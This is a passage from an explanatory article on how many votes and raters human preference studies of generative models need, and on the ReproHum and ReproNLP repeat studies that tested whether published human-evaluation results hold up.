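(Lee's appendix on ties gives 0.133 for what seems to be the same 10th-percentile Arena margin.)

The median margin in the table is 0.321, or a win rate of 82 per cent, which 26 votes would usually be enough to detect. Only the six closest pairs need hundreds of votes, with a median of about 500. The table therefore doesn't support the claim in the paper's abstract that most comparisons have small margins and need far more votes than researchers typically collect.

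Small studies can therefore be adequate when one model is much better. But Arena includes comparisons between strong and weak models, and Lee suggests that pairs with a clear winner also tended to collect more votes. A paper introducing a new model usually compares it with the best existing ones, so its margins are probably smaller than those typical of Arena.

Lee found margins of 0.10 or less in 710 of 5,016 image comparisons (14.2 per cent) from Pick-a-Pic. Each comparison covers two models on a single prompt, so the figure doesn't show how often two models are close overall. It is also imprecise because some comparisons had as few as 10 votes, and with 10 votes, two equally good pictures would have a margin above 0.10 about a third of the time. Close contests were more common in BigCodeArena, where people compare programs after running them. There, 27 of 66 pairs of models (41 per cent)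 had margins of 0.10 or less, although some pairs also had only 10 votes.

Lee also argues that curated prompts produce larger margins and so reduce the number of votes needed, but the MT-Bench margins in the table are slightly smaller than the Arena ones. A separate test with equal numbers of votes favoured MT-Bench, but it seems to have included many more Arena pairs. Lee attributes MT-Bench's advantage to win rates varying about 1.5 times as much between prompts in the Arena. However, nearly every Arena prompt had only one vote per pair of models, so its win rate could only be 0 or 100 per cent. MT-Bench questions had several votes each, and averaging these would reduce the variation even if the prompts were no better.

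Lee suggests planning a study by collecting 30 to 100 pilot votes and putting the observed margin into the formula. In the paper's example, a model wins 56 per cent of 50 votes, so the full study would need 731. But the 95 per cent interval around that pilot result runs from about 42 to 70 per cent. The true margin could be so large that 66 votes would be enough, or the other model could be better. It's safer to choose the smallest difference that would matter to users and collect enough votes to detect it.

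### What small studies do to published results

Card, Henderson and colleagues warned about small human evaluations in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020). They examined 117 comparisons in 41 papers from a 2019 language-processing conference. The comparisons used rating scales, not preference votes. People judged 100 outputs or fewer in 69 per cent of the experiments, and each output received three ratings in 57 per cent.

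The team estimated the power of such studies by simulation. It generated artificial ratings with a known difference between two models, ran the significance test, and repeated this many times to see how often the test detected the difference. The simulated raters differed in how generous they were and in how they responded to each model, and the outputs varied in quality. The team took the size of these variations from several large datasets.

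With the variation typical of those datasets, a study with three raters and 100 outputs had adequate power only if the models differed by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Even with low variation, detecting a difference of 0.05 with 100 outputs required at least ten ratings per output. The smallest gap in Otani's main study was 0.18 points on a five-point scale, or 0.045 on the scale from 0 to 1.

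Low power can also exaggerate published wins. Suppose the true win rate is 56 per cent and many teams each collect 100 votes. A result must reach about 60 per cent to be significant, and roughly one study in five will get there. If only those studies are published, every published win rate will be 60 per cent or more, and the published margins will be at least two-thirds too large. Repeating a small study that found a significant win will therefore probably give a smaller margin. Card and colleagues saw a slight tendency for larger studies to report smaller differences, which is consistent with this kind of selection but could easily have arisen by chance.

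### Several votes on the same prompt

The formula assumes that votes are independent, but votes on the same prompt usually aren't, because the raters see the same two outputs. If one picture has a badly drawn hand, all three raters may vote against it.

The design effect is the factor by which this dependence increases the variance. With m votes per prompt and a correlation of ρ between votes on the same prompt,

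design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Consider a study with 100 prompts and three raters per prompt, in which the new model wins 56 per cent of the 300 votes. Treating the votes as independent gives

56 ± 1.96 × √(0.56 × 0.44 / 300) × 100 = 56 ± 5.6

The interval runs from 50.4 to 61.6 per cent, so the win is significant. If the correlation is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6, and the 300 votes give about as much information as 188 independent ones. The interval widens by a factor of √1.6, or about 1.26, and runs from 48.9 to 63.1 per cent, so the win is no longer significant.

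A correlation of 0.3 is realistic. Krippendorff's alpha measures roughly the same quantity when researchers record votes by model name, and WorldJen's alpha was 0.273. The next table shows the effect of spreading the same 300 votes over fewer prompts.

| Votes per prompt | Prompts | Design effect | Equivalent independent votes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 1.0 | 300 | 56 ± 5.6 |
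| 3 | 100 | 1.6 | 188 | 56 ± 7.1 |
| 10 | 30 | 3.7 | 81 | 56 ± 10.8 |
| 30 | 10 | 9.7 | 31 | 56 ± 17.5 |

High agreement among raters makes this problem worse. If they always agreed, ρ would be 1, and a second vote on the same prompt would add no information about which model is better.

Lee reports that allowing for correlation within prompts made practically no difference to the Arena results. This was inevitable because more than 99.9 per cent of prompts appeared only once for a given pair of models. The finding therefore can't be generalised to studies that collect several votes on each prompt.

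### Thousands of votes from seven raters

Votes by the same person are also related, because people tend to apply the same tastes to every prompt.

Here is an invented study in which seven raters cast 100 votes each. The new model wins 80, 70, 60, 55, 50, 40 and 37 per cent of their votes, an average of 56 per cent. If all 700 votes are independent, the interval is 56 ± 3.7 and the win looks secure. But the raters plainly have different preferences, and another seven people could easily have a different average. Treating each rater's win rate as one observation gives

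56 ± 2.45 × 15.5/√7 = 56 ± 14.3

where 15.5 is the standard deviation of the seven win rates and 2.45 replaces 1.96 because there are so few raters. The interval now runs from about 42 to 70 per cent. Asking the same raters for more votes would hardly help. Even with unlimited votes from these seven people, the study would be only about as informative as single votes from 80 different people.

The narrow interval is correct if the claim is only about those seven raters. Papers usually claim more than that.

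Many teams calculate intervals by bootstrapping, as the VVR-Easy study did with its prompts. The interval depends on what they resample. For WorldJen's human ranking, Inbasekar and colleagues resampled individual votes and got intervals of about ±20 points on their rating scale. For the ranking by an automatic judge, they resampled whole prompts and got about ±65, more than three times as wide. The automatic ranking used 750 comparisons and the human one 2,696 votes, but that difference would explain intervals only about 1.9 times as wide. The human ranking probably looks too precise because resampling individual votes ignores the links between votes on the same prompt and between votes by the same rater. Ignoring the links between a rater's votes could be a serious problem here because three people cast most of them.

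A team can instead resample raters, keeping each rater's votes together. Some samples will then include one person three times and leave another out, so the spread of results shows how much depends on particular people. Resampling whole prompts does the same for prompts. *Beyond Prompt Adherence* (2026), a study of voice control in generated speech, reports intervals from both methods. On loudness, one method for selecting clips won 70.4 per cent of the votes, lost 6.7 per cent and tied the rest. The 95 per cent interval for its share of wins was 62.2 to 77.8 per cent when the researchers resampled requests, and 60.9 to 80.0 per cent when they resampled listeners. An interval that covered both sources of variation would be somewhat wider, but the method would almost certainly still be ahead.

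Bootstrapping works poorly with very few raters. In the invented study, resampling the seven raters would give an interval of only about ±11, instead of ±14.3. With three raters, only ten combinations are possible. A team with so few raters should publish each rater's win rate and avoid claims about people in general.

A mixed-effects model handles raters and prompts together. A simple version for preference votes is

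log(P / (1 − P)) = μ + u + v

P is the probability that a particular rater prefers the new model on a particular prompt. μ is the overall preference, u is the rater's own leaning, and v is the advantage the prompt gives the new model. The software estimates how much u and v vary and accounts for that variation when calculating the uncertainty in μ. It can also handle raters who cast different numbers of votes. Card and colleagues recommend statistical models of this kind for human evaluations, but three raters are too few for any model to estimate reliably how much people differ.

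*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* shows that accounting for who gave each rating, and in which batch, can change the p-value and the number of ratings needed. The researchers used safety labels that 123 people had given to the same 350 chatbot conversations to simulate a comparison between a model that matched the human labels and one with some of its answers randomly altered. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the models are equally good. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for accuracy was 0.019 when they resampled ratings separately within each conversation and 0.045 when they resampled whole raters. In a second dataset, the same people had labelled comments in batches of 20. Accounting for those batches raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500 on four of the eight measures. Safety labels differ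 from preference votes, but people's habits affect both.

### How many raters are enough

In the speech comparisons by Anand and colleagues, the ranking of seven systems reached a correlation of 0.95 with the final ranking after about 100 raters, while the ranking of five systems took about 200. The 0.95 threshold may explain why fewer systems needed more raters. Swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation to 0.964 in a ranking of seven, which still passes, but to 0.90 in a ranking of five, which fails. Anand and colleagues also warn that small differences in score remained uncertain after the order had settled.

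An older reanalysis of a 2013 speech competition, which Cooper and Yamagishi cite, found that the set of significant differences stabilised only at 30 listeners. None of these numbers is a general rule, because the number needed depends on how similar the systems are and how much the listeners differ.

Thomas et al. (2025), in *Generative Action Tell-Tales*, give a weaker argument for using fewer raters. They plotted the standard deviation of the ratings for several generated videos as they added raters, and concluded that their ratings were stable because it levelled off after about nine or ten. But a steady standard deviation only means that they had a good estimate of how much raters disagree. The standard error of the average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of raters, so it keeps shrinking as raters are added. If ratings on a five-point scale have a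 standard deviation of 1, the average of ten ratings still has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.7 points.

Otani's test with 60 ratings per image is a more direct demonstration. In small samples of those ratings, generated pictures sometimes scored higher than real photographs. The test exaggerates the usual risk, though, because the team chose 13 captions on which raters had disagreed in a pilot. For some images the ratings also formed several clusters, so an average could fall on a score that few people had given.

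Based on this test, Otani and colleagues suggest treating a gain of more than 0.5 points as a conservative sign of a real difference. This threshold may suit a small study, but it is too strict for a large one. Their own main study, which used 1,000 captions, found a significant difference of 0.18 points between LAFITE and CogView2. They also recommend reporting the effect size, which is the difference divided by the spread of the scores. For those two models it was also 0.18, so the difference was small compared with the variation from image to image.

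Researchers who need a dependable score for each individual output should use a different calculation. *PainterBench* (2026), which tests how creatively language models draw, sets the number of ratings per drawing at

k = 3(1 − ρ)/ρ, rounded up

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, rearranged to give the number of ratings each drawing needs for their average to have a reliability of at least 0.75. ρ is the correlation between two people's ratings of the same drawing. If ρ is 0.3, each drawing needs seven ratings.

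### Scores for more than two models

When many models are compared, a plain average of win rates can be unfair. A model compared mostly with weak opponents will win more often than an equally good one compared with strong opponents. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) gives this as the reason Chatbot Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, which accounts for the strength of each opponent.

The software looks for the set of strengths that makes the observed votes most probable. On the usual scale, a lead of D points corresponds to a win probability of

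1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

| Lead in points | Expected win rate | Independent votes for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% | about 12,700 |
| 20 | 52.9% | about 3,200 |
| 50 | 57.1% | about 515 |
| 100 | 64.0% | about 134 |
| 200 | 76.0% | about 39 |

The last column covers only direct votes between the two models. Votes comparing each model with shared rivals also provide information, so a large tournament may need fewer direct votes. A lead of 10 rating points looks more impressive than the equivalent win rate of 51.4 per cent.

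The Bradley–Terry model gives each system a single strength, so it assumes that preferences are consistent across opponents. If A beats B 60 per cent of the time and B beats C 60 per cent of the time, A should beat C about 69 per cent of the time. Real votes may not follow this pattern, for example if C is especially good at the kind of picture that A draws badly. The scores then cannot match all three win rates, so a paper should also report the win rate for each pair.

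First place can depend on very few votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the scores. Removing 0.003 per cent of the votes, equivalent to one or two in a dataset of 50,000, was enough to change the top model on Chatbot Arena. This is a worst case, since the researchers chose which votes to remove, and random losses would rarely have the same effect. The result mainly shows that the top two models were almost tied, and that announcing a single winner was misleading.

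Tests of stability can mislead. Inbasekar and colleagues report that their automatic judge ranked six models in the same order in all 500 resamples of 50 prompts. But two of the models were only 5 points apart, with intervals of roughly ±60, so resampling with replacement should often have swapped them. Each resample probably contained all 50 of the study's prompts, in which case the ranking could not have changed.

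### Testing many criteria

A team that asks about ten criteria has ten chances to find a significant difference. If the models are equally good and the criteria are unrelated, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5 per cent level is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40 per cent

Half of such false results would favour the rival, so the chance of at least one false win for the new model is about 22 per cent. These figures are somewhat lower when the criteria are related, as realism and visual quality are, and higher when a study compares the model with several rivals or uses several prompt sets.

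The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With ten criteria, each result needs a p-value below 0.005 instead of 0.05. The required number of votes rises from 2.63/δ² to about 4.18/δ², so detecting a 60 per cent win rate takes 418 votes instead of 263. Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues (2025), in *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech*, warn that such corrections can hide real differences. They also accept a single test of all the factors together, followed by comparisons between particular systems.

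Tukey's test, which Otani's team used, corrects for the number of pairs when researchers compare every model with every other. For most papers on a new model, it is better to name one main criterion before collecting votes, test it at the 5 per cent level, and describe the others as exploratory. The paper should still report the results for every criterion, including those on which the new model lost.

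### Stopping when the new model is ahead

Votes often arrive gradually, and checking the result along the way can produce false wins. If a team compares two equally good models, checks after every 100 votes up to 1,000, and stops as soon as the difference is significant, it will declare a winner about 19 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent with a single check. If it stops only when its own model is significantly ahead, it will claim a false win about 10 per cent of the time, compared with 2.5 per cent. This happens because the win rate fluctuates by chance, and each check is another opportunity to stop when it happens to be high.

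Stopping early also inflates the margin, because a result at the first check must reach about 60 per cent to be significant. Collecting another 200 votes because the first 300 were "nearly significant" causes the same problem.

Choosing the number of votes in advance avoids the extra risk of a false result that comes from checking repeatedly and stopping early. Teams that want to be able to stop early to save money can plan their checks and use a stricter threshold. With five equally spaced checks, requiring a p-value below about 0.016 each time keeps the overall risk of a false result at 5 per cent. Readers can't tell from a win rate whether a team stopped early, so the paper needs to state how the team chose the number of votes.

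### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equal

If a new model wins 52 of 100 votes, the difference is not significant. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 42 to 62 per cent, so the models could be equal, or either could have a substantial lead. A developer whose small model competes with an expensive one may be happy to report "no significant difference", and a smaller study makes that result more likely.

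In Otani's data, Stable Diffusion scored 2.87 for realism and GLIDE 2.67 on DrawBench's 200 prompts, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.10). On PartiPrompts, with 1,337 prompts, the scores were 3.05 and 2.71, and the difference was significant. Anyone who had seen only the DrawBench result might have called the two models equally realistic.

*Hearing's Blind Spots* (2026) reports a much smaller test, in which its author listened to pairs of synthetic speech clips and tried to tell which clip in each pair matched a third. In one condition the author was right five times out of six, with a 95 per cent interval of 44 to 97 per cent. That range includes both the 50 per cent expected from guessing and nearly perfect accuracy. The paper rightly states that the test was too small to establish that listeners can't hear the difference.

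Cooper and colleagues advise reviewers to check whether a test was rigorous enough to reveal a difference between two speech systems before accepting that they are equivalent. The test could, for example, use difficult sentences or direct comparisons.

To support a claim that two models are equal, a team should first decide the largest difference that would not matter. If it chooses 5 percentage points, the standard test requires the whole 90 per cent interval around the win rate to fall between 45 and 55 per cent. If the models really are equal, the team needs about 1,080 independent votes for a 90 per cent chance of passing. With fewer than about 270 votes, the interval around even an exact 50–50 split is too wide to pass.

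## What happened when published text studies were run again

Some researchers have checked published results directly by running the studies again with new raters. Most of these repeats come from ReproHum, a British-funded project in which about 20 laboratories repeated human evaluations of generated text. The laboratories reported their results through ReproNLP, a yearly shared task in which many teams work on the same problem and present their results in the same way. Many of the repeated studies used ratings, but several asked raters to choose between outputs, as a typical preference study does.

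### Most papers could not be repeated

*Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) describes how the project chose its studies. The team searched a leading language-processing conference and its sister journal for papers from 2018 to 2022 that mentioned "human evaluation" and "participants", and found 177. It removed papers without a new human evaluation, and those that would have cost more than about $2,000 in payments or needed specialists such as doctors, which left 116.

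Fewer than 5 per cent of the 116 papers came with enough public information for others to repeat the study. The team wrote to the authors, and 39 per cent replied. Many of those could not help, most often because they had left the job, usually a graduate student position, and had not kept the files. The team got all the details it wanted for experiments in only 15 papers, or 13 per cent.

In *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) checked the 5 per cent figure on 20 other randomly chosen papers. They could find both the outputs that raters judged and the form they filled in for only one paper. They estimate that about 20 per cent of studies are repeatable with authors' help. This figure is higher apparently because it includes papers with a few details still missing.

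ReproHum chose six experiments for its first phase, balancing small and large groups of raters and easy and difficult tasks. Later rounds offered experiments from 21 papers. Two laboratories were to repeat each experiment independently, and they could not contact the original authors or each other. To save money, each laboratory repeated only one criterion on one dataset. The project first tried to copy every detail of the originals but later gave this up as infeasible, and when something was unclear, both laboratories used the same agreed solution.

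The laboratories showed raters the original outputs, so their results measure the effect of changing the raters, but not of changing the prompts or outputs. New test material can add a lot of variation. In *QRA++*, Belz (2025) analysed eight runs of automatic essay-scoring software. Pairwise rankings of systems matched in 71 per cent of cases among four runs with the same test data and random seed, compared with 56 per cent among four with different data and seeds.

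### Calculating CV*

QRA++ is the set of measures that ReproNLP uses to compare runs. One is P, the share of pairs of systems that two runs rank in the same order. Another is the correlation between the two sets of scores. The third, CV*, measures how far apart the scores for a single system are:

CV* = 100 × (1 + 1/(4n)) × s*/m

Here n is the number of runs, m is the mean of the scores and s* is their standard deviation, corrected for the small number of runs. Scales have to start at 0, so a 1 to 5 scale becomes 0 to 4.

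Yao and colleagues (2022) built a system that writes questions and answers about children's stories. Its mean score for readability was 4.71 out of 5 in the original study and 3.85 in a 2025 repeat. The calculation goes like this:

1. Subtracting 1 from each score gives 3.71 and 2.85, with a mean of 3.28.
2. The standard deviation of two numbers is their difference divided by √2, so it is 0.86/1.414 = 0.608.
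3. The correction for two runs divides this by 0.798, which gives s* = 0.762.
4. CV* is 100 × 1.125 × 0.762/3.28 = 26.14.

With two runs, the corrections almost cancel out, and CV* nearly equals the difference between the two scores as a percentage of their mean. The ReproNLP organisers call values up to about 10 good, from 10 to about 30 medium, and anything higher poor. They based these bands on the results of earlier repeat studies, not on how large a difference would matter to a reader.

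The University of Bucharest had also repeated the readability test in 2024, so there are three sets of scores:

| | Original | Bucharest, 2024 | Twente, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written questions and answers | 4.95 | 4.71 | 4.38 |
| Yao's system | 4.71 | 4.52 | 3.85 |
| Older system | 4.08 | 4.17 | 3.14 |
| Lead of Yao's system over the older one | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| Mean CV* against the original | | 4.79 | 25.85 |

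The raters at the University of Twente scored all three sources lower by about the same amount, so the ranking stayed the same. By CV*, the Bucharest repeat was much closer to the original, but the lead of Yao's system shrank by almost half there, while it grew slightly in Twente. A reader therefore needs the lead, rather than CV*, to judge how much better the new system is.

CV* can be even more misleading for win rates. If a model wins 52 per cent of votes in the original study and 48 per cent in the repeat, CV* is 8, which counts as good, even though the other model won the repeat. At the other extreme, a study that counted repetitions in generated texts found none for one system, while the repeat found 13. That gives a CV* of 199.4, the highest possible value for two runs.

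Even so, the measure has spread to other fields. *RecourseBench* (2026) uses it to check published results for software that tells people what they could change to get a different decision from an algorithm.

### The 2025 results

Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, report eight repeats of six experiments.

| Original study | What raters did | Raters in each repeat | Mean CV* | Pairwise rankings kept |
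|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues (2021) | Chose the most and least informative of four summaries | 7 | 1.08 | 6 of 6 |
| Hosking and Lapata (2021) | Chose the paraphrase closer in meaning to the original | 120 | 4.11 | 6 of 6 in both repeats |
| Yao and colleagues (2022) | Rated readability | 5 | 25.85 | 3 of 3 |
| Reif and colleagues (2022) | Rated how well a rewritten sentence kept its meaning | 6 | 29.86 | 6 of 15 |
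| Gu and colleagues (2022) | Chose the better of two summaries | 4 | 33.89 | 1 of 1 in one repeat, 0 of 1 in the other |
| August and colleagues (2022) | Said whether a scientific definition contained an error | 2 | 58.71 | 1 of 3 |

Adding up the last column would not give a meaningful success rate. Reif's study would supply 15 of the 41 comparisons and Gu's only two. The pairs within a study are also related, because a system that moves from top to bottom changes its order with every other system. In Reif's study, a system called Paraphrase scored highest in the original and lowest in the repeat, which accounts for five of the nine lost rankings. The original scores were also close together, with five of the six systems between 85 and 91 out of 100.

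The repeats of Hosking and Lapata's study gave the most encouraging result for preference studies. Each system's score was the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost, which is easy to convert to a win rate. The best system's win rate was 79 per cent in the original and 78.5 per cent in both repeats.

Gu's study also asked for preferences, but reported average ranks. When two systems are compared, an average rank of 1.38 means that the system came second in 38 per cent of comparisons. If ties count as half a win, the new system's win rate was 59.5 per cent in the original study, 53 per cent in the repeat at Dublin City University and 48.5 per cent in the repeat at Bielefeld University. The Dublin repeat counts as confirming the result and the Bielefeld repeat as contradicting it, but their win rates were closer to each other than either was to the original. With roughly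 65 comparisons, each win rate would have a 95 per cent confidence interval of about ±12 percentage points, so chance could explain all these differences.

Dublin's ranks also imply that about 40 per cent of its comparisons were ties, compared with 5 per cent in the other two runs. Raters were supposed to give both summaries the same rank only if they were identical, so Dublin may have handled ties differently. This is probably why its CV* against the original was worse than Bielefeld's (43.46 versus 23.25), although Dublin found the same winner.

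In August's study, the original raters agreed that 16, 33 and 67 per cent of three systems' definitions contained errors. The new raters' figures were 57, 51 and 54 per cent, so they saw practically no difference between the systems.

### The 2024 results

*The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) reports the results of the project's laboratories for nine experiments. A dash means only one repeat was complete.

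| Original study | Criterion | Mean CV* | Rankings kept, one repeat | Rankings kept, other repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castro Ferreira and colleagues (2018) | Clarity | 3.44 | 12 of 15 | – |
| Shardlow and Nawaz (2019) | Ease of understanding medical texts | 5.95 | 6 of 6 | – |
| Hosking and colleagues (2022) | Meaning kept in a paraphrase | 6.15 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Gabriel and colleagues (2022) | Social acceptability | 10.46 | 2 of 3 | – |
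| Liu and colleagues (2021) | Fluency | 21.99 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| August and colleagues (2022) | Fluency | 26.87 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Atanasova and colleagues (2020) | Coverage of important points | 28.16 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Feng and colleagues (2021) | Informativeness | 55.52 | 12 of 21 | 18 of 21 |
| Kasner and Dusek (2022) | Number of repetitions | 149.72 | 11 of 15 | – |

Three rankings in Castro Ferreira's study changed when it was run again, despite its excellent CV*. All six sources had scored between 4.90 and 5.42 on a seven-point scale, so small changes in their scores were enough to reorder them.

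Liu's study looks like a failure in both repeats, but this is largely due to the treatment of ties. Raters saw texts from a system called DExperts and a rival, and said which was more fluent or called a tie. Belz and Thomson took the most common answer as the finding. Against GPT-2, the original answers were 30 per cent for DExperts, 40 per cent ties and 30 per cent for GPT-2. At Heriot-Watt University they were 39, 23 and 38. The most common answer changed from a tie to a win for DExperts, so the finding counted as lost. With ties split equally, the win rates of DExperts were:

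| Rival | Original | Heriot-Watt | Santiago de Compostela |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50% | 50.5% | 51% |
| DAPT | 45.5% | 51% | 44.5% |
| PPLM | 53% | 57% | 53% |
| GeDi | 54% | 55% | 50.5% |

Only one of the eight repeated win rates reversed an original lead, and in that case DExperts was just two points ahead of its rival. Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser, who ran the Heriot-Watt repeat, concluded in *ReproHum #0927-03* that they could not reproduce the original results. They noticed that their raters were more inclined to choose one text over the other, and they lacked full information about the original study and access to its pool of raters.

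Repeating only one criterion can also give a false impression of a whole study. When a laboratory repeated Gabriel's study, two of the three rankings for social acceptability held, and the third had been a tie. But the laboratory also had its raters score overall quality, and Belz reports that the order of the three systems on that criterion was completely reversed.

### The 2023 results

The six experiments in the first phase, two of which were preference studies, were each repeated twice. *The 2023 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2023) reports that no repeat gave the original ranking on every criterion, though some came close.

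In one of them, listeners compared German speech from a new training method with speech from a baseline method, using two speech systems, Tacotron and FastSpeech. In the original study, the new method won on Tacotron by 52 to 11 per cent, with the rest ties, and lost on FastSpeech by 25 to 31. In a repeat in Zurich with 157 raters, it won on FastSpeech by 50 to 12 and drew on Tacotron at 29 per cent each. These figures closely match the original if the names of the two systems are swapped. A repeat in Darmstadt pointed the same way. Somebody had probably mixed up the audio files, an error that more raters would not have corrected, but Belz and Thomson could not establish what had happened or which scores belonged to which system.

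The other preference study compared summaries of basketball games from five sources. One source, a system that filled in fixed templates, had a win rate for grammar of 19 per cent in the original study, 38 per cent in a repeat in Chicago and 59 per cent in a repeat in Tilburg. Nobody has explained why it ranked last in the original and in Chicago but first in Tilburg.

The ranking in Chicago was nearly the same, but the margins were much smaller. For grammar, human-written summaries fell from 19 points above an even split to 7 above, while the templates went from 31 below to 12 below. Both margins shrank by slightly more than 60 per cent, which is what would happen if that share of the votes had become random. The raters were crowd workers, so carelessness is a plausible cause, but people who cared less about the differences could have produced the same numbers.

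Earlier repeats were no more reassuring. *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* includes one preference study, which had 25 raters originally and 11 in the repeat. In the repeat, fluent non-native speakers showed the same preference as the original raters, but native speakers showed the opposite one.

### What the more repeatable studies had in common

Across the rounds from 2023 to 2025, Belz and colleagues noticed that studies with more raters tended to produce more similar results when repeated. With one exception, every criterion judged by seven or more raters had a CV* below 23. Comparisons between outputs had an average CV* of 16.35, compared with 23.06 for direct ratings. The worst results came from asking people to count things, such as repetitions.

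Comparisons have an advantage here, because a strict group of raters can't lower every system's score as the Twente raters did. But the studies also differed in their tasks and number of raters, and there are only 26 criteria, so it's hard to know how much the format itself helped.

### A flaw in every first-phase experiment

The project's first list of errors covered five of the six experiments. By the time Thomson and colleagues published their account, they had found at least one flaw in all six. They don't name the papers, partly because they think such mistakes probably occur in every researcher's work.

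Some of the mistakes were in code. One script was meant to show raters the outputs of four systems and a human-written text, but it loaded one system's outputs twice and left out another's. The authors said they introduced this mistake after the experiment, while documenting the code, so it may not have affected the published result. But anyone who repeated the study with the public code would have tested the wrong outputs. In another script, each new error that raters marked in a sentence overwrote the previous one. If three sentences contained two, one and one errors, the script would count three errors instead of four, which favours systems that make several mistakes in the same sentence.

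One response form required raters to count the sentences in a text and type one score per sentence, separated by commas. The team saw people enter two scores for a text with three sentences, so nobody could tell which sentence had no score.

Several teams had excluded data improperly. One barred raters whose answers looked wrong, without a recorded rule, but kept their earlier work. Another had three people rate the same ten dialogues, then used only the scores of the person it considered most experienced. The clearest example is in a paper outside the six, where four people rated each sentence from 0 to 2. The researchers dropped any rating whose distance from the median was greater than the average distance. Ratings of 1, 1, 2 and 0 have a median of 1 and an average distance from it of 0.5, so only the two 1s remain and the raters seem to agree perfectly. The usual rule allows three times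 the average distance and would have kept all four ratings.

Some papers also misreported their numbers. One reported using 50 inputs for each of two settings when it had used 25, and another gave different percentages for the same system in its text and in a figure. A third published its crowd workers' identification codes, which breaches their privacy but doesn't affect the result.

Thomson and colleagues do not estimate how many of these flaws changed a paper's conclusion. Readers rarely learn of such flaws. In the ten years to 2022, the journal included in the project's search published only one correction of an error in running an experiment. Datasheets and preregistration could prevent some of these flaws, particularly the improvised exclusions.

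### Why repeats fail

A repeat can give a different result even when the original was sound, because the new raters are unusual, the study is too small, or the repeat contains a mistake. Thomson, Reiter and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility* that identical experiments can give different results because of the sample of raters or items, not only because of poor practice. They recommend reviews that combine many comparable studies, which barely exist in this field.

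Small studies often contradict each other even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose the better model's true win rate is 56 per cent and two teams each collect 100 independent votes. Each team has about an 89 per cent chance of seeing that model ahead, so the two teams will name different winners roughly one time in five. August's study had only two raters, so one unusually strict person made up half the panel.

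A flaw in the original study can also have less effect than it seems. In a first-phase study of translation errors, the script that calculated the results had a bug. Charles University in Prague repeated the study and analysed its own data with and without the bug. One of the main figures was 22.1 per cent with the bug and 22.6 per cent without it. The published figure was 39.4 per cent, so something else must explain most of the difference between the original and the repeat.

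Some original results are uncertain for reasons unrelated to the raters. Atanasova's team had kept its raw answers but not the script that turned them into scores. Two laboratories recalculated the scores from those answers. Their results differed from each other, and neither set matched the published scores.

### Using language models to settle contradictions

A third group of raters could help when one repeat confirms a study and another contradicts it, but hiring them costs money. Huidrom and Belz (2025), in *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, tried language models instead. They gave the models the same instructions and outputs as the human raters, and used as many models per item as there had been raters. They tested this on the studies by Atanasova and Feng and on the basketball summaries, each of which had two conflicting repeats.

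In all three cases, the models' scores agreed with those from the original study and the same one of the two repeats. For Feng's meeting summaries, the scores from the original, the Charles University repeat and nine panels of models correlated with one another at 0.89 to 0.99. The scores from the Bielefeld repeat had correlations of around zero with all of them. Huidrom and Belz argue that one outlying result is more likely to be wrong than all the others.

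That argument would be stronger if the results were independent. The nine panels were different combinations of the same six models, and language models learn from much the same text, so they may share biases. Atanasova's study compared only three systems, and three scores can easily line up by chance. *Ask Me Like I'm Human* (2025), by the same two researchers, describes how hard it is to predict whether an LLM judge will work in a new setting.

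The 2025 round used the method on three more studies, with mixed success. For August's definitions, the models agreed with the original on all three rankings, which suggests that the two new raters were unusual. For Reif's study, the models matched 10 of 15 rankings in the original and 9 of 15 in the repeat, so the result was inconclusive. For Gu's summaries, Belz and colleagues count the models as agreeing with the original and with Dublin. But the average ranks were 1.33 and 1.35, equivalent to a 51 per cent win rate for the new system. That is practically a tie and gives little reason to believe the original 59.5 per cent.

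Belz and colleagues stress that a repeat study is not necessarily poor just because its results differ from the models'. Outside evidence can show that a rater was wrong about whether a definition contains a factual error. But when people prefer a different summary, a mismatch with the models is at most a sign that their taste is uncommon.

### How far the results apply to other studies

The project could repeat only studies whose authors answered its messages and still had their files. Such authors are probably more careful than average, so the studies it could not repeat may contain more flaws. Medical research suggests that many flaws go unnoticed when the underlying data are not available. Thomson and colleagues cite an examination of trials submitted to a journal, which found flaws in 44 per cent of those that came with individual patient data and in 2 per cent of those that did not.

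The cost limit could have the opposite effect because it excluded the most expensive studies, which tend to have more judgements and should give steadier results. HunyuanImage's comparison, for example, is much larger than one in which two people check definitions.

The tasks are also very different from most current uses of generative models. Most involve summarising, paraphrasing, simplifying or similar work on short texts, with one study of speech and none of images. The project first selected papers in July 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and none of the studies in the tables compares general-purpose chatbots. Today's systems make mistakes that are harder to spot, so small studies of them could be even less repeatable.

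The organisers expected 2025 to be the last round of ReproNLP, and there seems to have been no round in 2026. Some of the planned second repeats, including the one for Reif's study, were still missing when the organisers wrote their report.

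## Whether wins hold in independent comparisons and public arenas

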